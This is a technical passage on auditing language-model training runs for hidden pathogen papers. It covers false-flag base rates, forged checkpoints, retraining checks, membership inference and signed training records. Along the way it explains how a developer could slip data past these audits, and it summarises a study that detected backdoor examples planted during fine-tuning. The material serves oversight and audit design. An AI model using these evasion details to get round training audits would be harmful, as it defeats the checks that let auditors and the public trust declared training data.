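Even a good test can produce mostly false flags if few developers hide data. Suppose 2 per cent of runs contain hidden pathogen papers, and the audit flags 60 per cent of those runs and 5 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 runs, 20 contain hidden papers, and the audit flags 12 of them. It also flags 49 of the other 980. Only 12 of the 61 flags, about one in five, are correct.

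The result depends heavily on the first two numbers in each row of this table, which keeps the detection rate at 60 per cent:

| Runs with hidden data | Honest runs flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 8% |
| 2% | 5% | 20% |
| 2% | 1% | 55% |
| 20% | 5% | 75% |

The first row may be the most realistic for a simple audit. The auditor's 5 per cent target, with a z of 3.48, covers only false flags that arise by chance. Changes in the learning rate, better-processed papers and thresholds in the data mixture will add others unless the expected curve allows for them.

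Nobody knows what proportion of developers hide data, and that proportion would depend on how likely they thought they were to be caught. An auditor should therefore not report the false-alarm rate as the chance that the developer is innocent. In the example, a flag raises the probability of hidden data from 2 per cent to 20 per cent, which justifies a closer look but is far too low to support an accusation. If the run is not flagged, the probability falls from 2 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

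Two measures can provide much stronger evidence than one if their errors are independent. In that case, a second test with the same error rates would raise the 20 per cent to about 75 per cent. But loss and question scores can both improve for many of the same innocent reasons, such as a larger share of scientific data in the annealing phase, so the real increase would be smaller.

### Additions too small to flag

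Any workable threshold will miss some hidden data. If a model gained the full 11.9 points evenly over 100 segments, it would gain 0.12 points in each, or little more than one extra correct answer. No comparison of neighbouring checkpoints could separate that from noise. A comparison with reference models might still reveal the total gain, but probably not a total of only one or two points.

Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this. At a z of 1.64, a run with no undeclared data would produce about ten false alarms in 200 tests, and the auditor couldn't tell which segments to investigate.

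How much text counts as small also depends on the model, because larger models learn rarer facts.

### Whether anyone has tested the complete audit

The 60 per cent in the example above is a guess, because no one appears to have published a test of the whole method, from private papers and an expected curve to a threshold with measured rates of detection and false alarms.

The protocol by Choi and colleagues comes closest to a full audit. Their auditor uses the same validation texts at every checkpoint to reduce noise, then retrains suspicious segments, along with some others as a baseline in case the developer added data to every segment. But the protocol isn't designed to look for a single excluded subject. Other researchers have tested separate parts of the audit, such as whether question scores respond to filtering and whether comparison with other models can reveal inflated scores. Good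 results on each part don't guarantee that the parts will work together, because errors in the expected curve carry over into every later step.

In a fair, blind test of the audit, one team would train a set of small models on a filtered corpus, secretly add pathogen-like but harmless papers to the training data of half of them, and vary the learning rate and data mixture in all of them. A second team would receive only the checkpoints and declarations. Suppose there were 40 runs, and the auditors flagged 12 of the 20 models with added papers and one of the 20 others. The 95 per cent confidence interval would be 36 to 81 per cent for the detection rate and would extend up to 25 per cent for the false alarm rate. Even 40 runs would therefore be too few to show whether the audit keeps false alarms to 5 per cent or less.

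## Following up a flag

A single flag is quite likely to be false, so the auditor should start with the checks that take the least work. Most of the checks can turn up an innocent explanation for a gain or narrow down where it came from. Retraining the segment is the only direct test of whether the declared data could have produced the gain.

### Checking that the checkpoints are genuine

The auditor should first confirm that the checkpoints come from the run the developer described. Choi and colleagues simulated two ways of faking them. In one, called a gluing attack, the developer hands over checkpoints from one run and then switches to another run, whose earlier training data it never declares. When the researchers switched between two GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint, the weights appeared to move abnormally far at the join. The checkpoints after the join also showed no memorization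 of the data declared before it, whereas checkpoints from a genuine run still show slight memorization of older segments.

In an interpolation attack, the developer invents checkpoints by averaging two real ones in varying proportions. Choi and colleagues found that a developer can choose proportions that make the validation loss look perfectly regular, which could remove a suspicious jump from the auditor's plot. But the memorization test exposed the invented checkpoints using just 1 per cent of the declared data because, unlike real ones, they didn't predict the data from their own segments unusually well.

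The auditor should therefore run this test on every segment, including those with no flag. Testing a whole run takes about 1.3 per cent of the training compute. Passing the test doesn't rule out extra data.

### Closer checkpoints, leaked documents and recipe changes

Next, the auditor can ask for extra checkpoints from within the flagged segment. Suppose the developer trained on a thousand hidden papers, totalling 10 million tokens, in a short burst. The papers make up only 0.01 per cent of a 100-billion-token segment, but with OLMo's batch size they make up 0.24 per cent of a 1,000-step stretch and 2.4 per cent of a 100-step stretch, so their effect is much easier to see. If the developer spread the papers evenly through the segment, closer checkpoints don't raise the share, but the hazardous loss should fall steadily instead of dropping at one point.

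If the developer didn't keep more closely spaced checkpoints, Choi and colleagues suggest that it could retrain the segment on its own machines, save checkpoints more often and let the auditor repeat the checks on them. The auditor should request the same for a few unflagged segments, so that the developer doesn't learn which one looks suspicious.

If the auditor has the declared dataset, the next step is to count the pathogen papers that the filter missed, both in the flagged segment and in the neighbouring ones. If the flagged segment contains ten times as many, leakage is a good explanation. If all the segments contain about the same number, the auditor still has to explain why the loss fell in only one of them.

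The auditor also asks about changes to the learning rate, data mixture, text format and weight averaging, since any of these can cause a gain without undeclared data. The auditor should request the original logs for the whole run rather than a written explanation of one segment, because a developer could tailor the explanation to the flag. The auditor should then test whatever the developer says, for example by scoring the papers in both the old and the new format.

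### Measuring how far the weights moved

The distance between two checkpoints, $\|W_i - W_{i-1}\|_2$, takes almost no compute to calculate. It is hard to interpret without the declared learning rate.

Choi and colleagues tested whether this distance reveals undeclared data. Their GPT-2 run had 18 segments of about 491.5 million tokens each, and they secretly added data to the first, tenth or last segment. In some runs they added text from the same web collection equal to 50 per cent of the segment (about 246 million tokens). In others they added code from GitHub equal to 5 per cent of the segment (about 25 million tokens). They used four random seeds.

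The memorization test missed these additions, but the weight changes spiked at the altered segments, showing which ones to check. Retraining then exposed the additions. When Choi and colleagues retrained those segments on the declared data alone, the resulting weights were further from the reported weights than repeated honest runs were from each other.

They repeated the experiment on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, adding data from the same source equal to 1/32 of a segment's data. Retraining again revealed the addition, but they mention a visible spike only for the altered segment in the middle of the run.

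A developer can avoid the spike by replacing declared documents with hidden ones, which keeps the amount of training the same. Choi and colleagues test for missing documents by counting the declared documents that the model failed to memorize even slightly. This count gives an upper limit on the share the developer skipped. For a Pythia model with 1 billion weights and checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, the limit was about 5 per cent even when nothing was missing. A developer who replaced 0.24 per cent of the data would easily stay below it.

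Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their defences would miss a modest amount of data added in a small number of segments. Such an addition may be too small to cause a spike, and an auditor who retrains segments at random will probably miss it. If the auditor retrains 20 of 100 segments, the chance of including at least one with hidden data is 90 per cent when 10 segments contain it, but 20 per cent when only one does. The hazardous loss is most useful in such cases because it can direct the auditor to a segment whose weights moved a normal distance.

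### Retraining the segment

Retraining starts from the reported checkpoint $W_{i-1}$, uses the declared data, order and settings, and produces new weights $\hat{W}_i$ to compare with the reported $W_i$. Choi and colleagues use a reproduction error from earlier work on Proof-of-Learning:

$$e_i = \frac{\|\hat{W}_i - W_i\|_2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{W}_i - W_{i-1}\|_2 + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|_2\right)}$$

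The error is the distance between the reported and retrained weights, divided by the average distance that training moved them. For example, if the reported weights moved 10 units, the retrained weights moved 9.6, and the two ended up 1.2 apart, the error is 1.2 / 9.8, or about 0.12.

Honest repeats of the same training segment differ because of hardware noise, so the auditor should retrain the segment several times to judge whether a difference of 0.12 is large. If the repeats differ from each other by 0.05 to 0.07, 0.12 is a clear outlier. Lowering the tolerance catches more additions of undeclared data but produces more false alarms.

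Retraining a segment of 100 billion tokens takes 5 per cent of the compute used for a 2-trillion-token run, so three repeats take 15 per cent. If more closely spaced checkpoints have narrowed the jump to 1,000 steps, each repeat takes only about 0.2 per cent. The auditor also needs hardware that can run the developer's training code, which may be impossible to obtain if the developer uses its own specialized chips.

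#### Comparing losses as well as weights

The reproduction error doesn't show what the missing data was about. To find out, the auditor can compute the loss of both the reported and the retrained checkpoint on the hazardous and control papers. If the reported checkpoint predicts pathogen papers much better than the retrained one, but the two predict ordinary microbiology papers equally well, the missing data was probably about pathogens.

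An experiment on OLMo 2 suggests that this comparison could be very sensitive. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for the 1-billion-parameter model in the original order, but replaced 0.135 per cent of the tokens with new documents, mostly arXiv papers. They then compared the result with the official model.

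The altered model's loss was 0.042 lower on arXiv papers that had not been inserted, but the average difference between two official runs that differed only in data order was 0.0001 on text that was never inserted. The inserted arXiv papers came to 60.8 million tokens, about 0.12 per cent of the training data, whereas code made up 5 per cent in the GPT-2 experiment.

This is also good evidence for the audit's assumption that hidden papers improve predictions of papers the model has never read. But the gain was for arXiv papers in general, and some of it may have come from their layout. When Banaei and colleagues inserted papers as text derived from LaTeX, a typesetting format, and tested the model on text from the PDFs, the effect of training on a paper was only about 35 per cent as large. They also can't rule out that differences in hardware contributed. An auditor would need to repeat the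 experiment with one narrow subject to learn how small an addition this method can detect.

If the retrained checkpoint shows the same drop in hazardous loss as the reported one, the declared data and settings are enough to produce the drop. The auditor can then withdraw the flag without knowing whether the cause was a leak, a change in the mixture or a new mechanism in the model. Retraining starts from the reported $W_{i-1}$, however, which could still contain the effects of data hidden in earlier segments.

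#### Checking one step at a time

In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) propose a less compute-intensive check for ongoing training. In their Proof-of-Training-Steps, the trainer reports the weights before and after a single step and the batch it claims to have used. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the model's last layers, then measures how far their weights are from the reported ones. Freezing the earlier layers introduces little error over a single step because both calculations start from the same weights.

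They tested this during fine-tuning on four models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. The trainer secretly included backdoor examples, which teach a model to misbehave when a trigger phrase appears. Checking only the output layer detected the attack in three of the models when 10 per cent of the batch was poisoned, but in Llama 3.2 only when 50 per cent was. Checking a few more layers improved detection, including for Llama. The check was up to three times faster than the training step.

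Ten per cent of a pretraining batch is a lot of text. With OLMo's batch size, it is 420,000 tokens, or 42 papers of 10,000 tokens each. One hidden paper per batch would be 0.24 per cent, far below anything Seddik and colleagues tested. Detection also weakened when the auditor checked several steps at once, because the frozen layers became outdated. The method assumes that both sides use identical hardware. For a finished run with checkpoints thousands of steps apart, the auditor has to retrain the whole model over the segment instead.

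### Testing named documents

Sometimes the auditor suspects a specific collection, such as a commercial set of virology papers that a former employee mentioned. A membership inference test is meant to determine whether a model trained on a given document, usually by checking whether the model's loss on it is unusually low.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that such tests can't provide convincing proof because nobody can establish how often they accuse an innocent developer. For a document $x$, a model $f$ and a test result $T(f, x)$ that counts as positive when it falls in a region $S$, the false-positive rate is

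$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\left[T(f, x) \in S\right]$$

Here $D_0$ is the developer's training data without $x$. To measure this rate, a tester would have to train many models on $D_0$, but outsiders don't know what is in $D_0$ and couldn't afford to train the models.

A common substitute is to run the test on documents published after training ended. Zhang and colleagues object that newer documents differ from older ones in topic and wording, so a model may find them harder for reasons unrelated to training. Unpublished drafts avoid some of these differences, but publishing a document also changes what other people write. A model could learn a published paper's findings from reviews that cite it, without training on the paper itself.

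This objection is weaker against an auditor who has the declared data and the checkpoints, because retraining one segment without the suspect papers produces the kind of model the test requires. But the auditor can train only a few such models. With three retrained models, an honest checkpoint has a one in four chance of giving the most extreme result of all four models. Lowering the false-positive rate requires either more retraining runs or assumptions about how the results vary.

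#### What the tests detect in practice

Researchers can use open models to test these methods fairly. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a checkpoint from partway through a training run and compares documents the model had already seen with documents it had not yet reached. Because the developers shuffled the data, the two groups should otherwise be alike. Simple classifiers with no access to the model did no better than chance at telling them apart, which confirmed this. On an older benchmark that separated documents by date, such a classifier identified 94.7 per cent of the training documents at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

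Wang and colleagues tried six published methods on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. They measured each with the AUC, the probability that a random training document scores higher than a random document from outside the training data. The highest AUC was 0.513, not significantly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. This is consistent with the memorization Choi and colleagues found, because they averaged over many documents from the most recent segment, and most of the documents in this test came from much earlier in training.

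Comparing the model with a suitable reference model makes it much easier to detect whether it trained on a collection. In the OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert. The table shows results for documents they inserted once, using the change in loss relative to each reference. The last column is the number of pairs needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at a 5 per cent false-positive rate.

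| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of several methods) | 0.566 | Not given |
| Checkpoint from before the 50 billion tokens | 0.603 | 87 |
| Official run with a different data order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Official run with the same data order | 0.767 | 13 |

An auditor always has the earlier checkpoint, and retraining the segment provides something close to the run with a different order. Either can be good enough for testing a collection, but not for settling whether the developer used one particular paper. Even with the best reference, this method identified only 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Repetition makes single documents easier to identify, and the method identified 79 per cent of papers inserted eight times.

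The matched papers are essential. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that they had never inserted into the training data with posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. In over 99.9 per cent of trials, the test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the papers, because the model had become better at arXiv papers generally. Comparing suspect virology papers with general biology papers could cause the same error.

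In a real audit, the developer doesn't choose papers at random, so even well-matched papers may differ in ways the auditor can't see. Following both groups across checkpoints helps with this. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the average difference between the inserted documents and their partners stayed within 0.0011 of zero until the model trained on the inserted documents, and then jumped. If suspect papers show this pattern in the flagged segment, a permanent difference between the groups can't explain the jump.

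#### Planting a marker in advance

Zhang and colleagues accept a test that uses random codes. Before publishing a paper, a journal could add a code chosen at random from a large set $\mathcal{X}$. An auditor would later rank all the possible codes by how well the model predicts them. If the model never trained on the chosen code, the chance that the code ranks among the top $k$ is at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. With a million possible codes, the chance of it ranking in the top ten by coincidence is at most 1 in 100,000.

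They also accept watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the text, and long passages that a model reproduces word for word. Markers and watermarks help only with documents that carried them before the developer collected its data. A model is unlikely to reproduce a paper word for word if it trained on it only once.

### Showing that a collection was not used

When a membership test finds nothing, the model may still have trained on the documents. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that can provide evidence that it did not. The paper finds that two models that have not trained on a set of documents tend to rank them in a similar order of difficulty, and that training on the documents disturbs this order. On PubMed abstracts, the rankings of two Pythia models had a correlation of 0.84, which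 fell to 0.33 after the smaller model trained on the abstracts and 6 billion tokens of other text.

The test needs a reference model $R$ that is known not to have trained on the collection. The auditor makes a copy of it, $D$, and trains the copy on the collection while also teaching it to imitate the target model $T$. The auditor then compares two rank correlations:

$$\Delta = \rho(R, T) - \rho(D, T)$$

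If the target's ranking is closer to that of the untrained reference, $\Delta$ is positive. A value reliably above zero is evidence that the developer did not use the collection, but a lower value is inconclusive.

Shetty and colleagues tested the method on eight collections. It correctly cleared every model that had not trained on them and never cleared the one that had. But it depends heavily on the reference model. When they used a smaller one, with 70 or 160 million weights, the test wrongly cleared three of the four collections they tried that had been used in training. For a large commercial model, an auditor may struggle to find a reference model that is strong enough and has not trained on pathogen papers.

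The test also provides little evidence about other documents on the same subject. Shetty and colleagues trained a model on half of each collection and tested it on the other half. They cleared the unused half in seven of the eight cases, even though the model had trained on very similar documents. A developer could therefore pass the test on one list of virology papers after training on another. The method also can't handle a collection the developer used only in part.

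### Records made during training

All of these methods infer what happened in training from the traces it left. Liu and Sharma instead propose a cryptographic record, called a Training Witness, that documents each update as it happens. The software records compact fingerprints of the data and of the weights and optimizer state before and after the update. It signs each entry and links it to the previous one, so the developer can't later remove or alter an entry without breaking the chain. It also replays a random sample of updates to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change.

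With this record, a checker can ask whether the developer used a particular piece of text, and in a fully open run can also confirm that it did not. More importantly for the pathogen audit, the record can show that the list of training data is complete. An auditor who has the data can then search it for hazardous papers without worrying that the developer left some out. No test on the finished weights can show that the list is complete, because a small amount of hidden data may leave no measurable trace.

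The assurance depends on how many updates the software replays. Liu and Sharma replayed about 1 per cent in their main tests. If a developer falsifies $k$ updates and the software checks each with an independent probability of 1 per cent, the chance that all of them escape detection is $0.99^k$. Ten million tokens of pathogen papers would have a 0.004 per cent chance of escaping if they were spread over 1,000 batches, but a 97 per cent chance if they were packed into three of OLMo's large batches. The effect of such a short burst on the model would probably fade unless it came near the end of training, so it would make sense to replay more updates there.

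In Liu and Sharma's tests, the system increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by up to 11 per cent. It detected added data that Choi and colleagues' statistical checks missed. However, it runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma have to assume that the developer can't forge, copy or modify the program that signs the record. A search for exact text would miss a paraphrased paper, so the auditor still needs to examine the data itself.

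Choi and colleagues suggest a simpler precaution, which is to calculate the run's random seed from a cryptographic hash of the whole dataset. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data, so changing one character of one document would produce a completely different order. This makes it very hard for a developer to finish training and then invent a false dataset that fits the checkpoints. But the developer could still insert extra batches between the declared ones.

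### What the auditor can say about the developer

The table gives the strongest statement that each result supports on its own.

| Result | What the auditor can say |
|---|---|
| The checkpoints fail the memorization test | The files don't match the declared training, for reasons still unknown |
| The declared segment contains many more pathogen papers than its neighbours | The filter failed, and the developer was wrong to say that it had removed the papers |
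| A declared recipe change reproduces the gain | The gain is not evidence of undeclared data |
| Retraining reproduces the gain | The declared data and settings are enough to explain this segment |
| Retraining repeatedly gives different weights but the same hazardous loss | The declaration for this segment is wrong or incomplete, but the error may have nothing to do with pathogens |
| Retraining repeatedly gives a much higher hazardous loss and the same control loss | The developer probably trained on undeclared material about pathogens |
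| A named collection passes a well-matched membership test | The developer probably trained on much of the collection or on close copies |
| The rank-correlation test clears a collection | The developer probably did not train on that collection |
| The auditor can't retrain the segment, and the other checks find nothing | The gain remains unexplained |

Even the strongest of these results doesn't prove that the developer lied. Before publishing a finding, the auditor should show it to the developer and ask for the original data-loading logs, because an unrecorded setting could also make retraining fail. If the logs include the papers missing from the declaration and the developer corrects it, the evidence supports a charge of poor record-keeping. An accusation of concealment needs evidence of what people at the company knew, such as messages about leaving the papers out of the declaration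 or logs that someone altered after the auditor asked for them.
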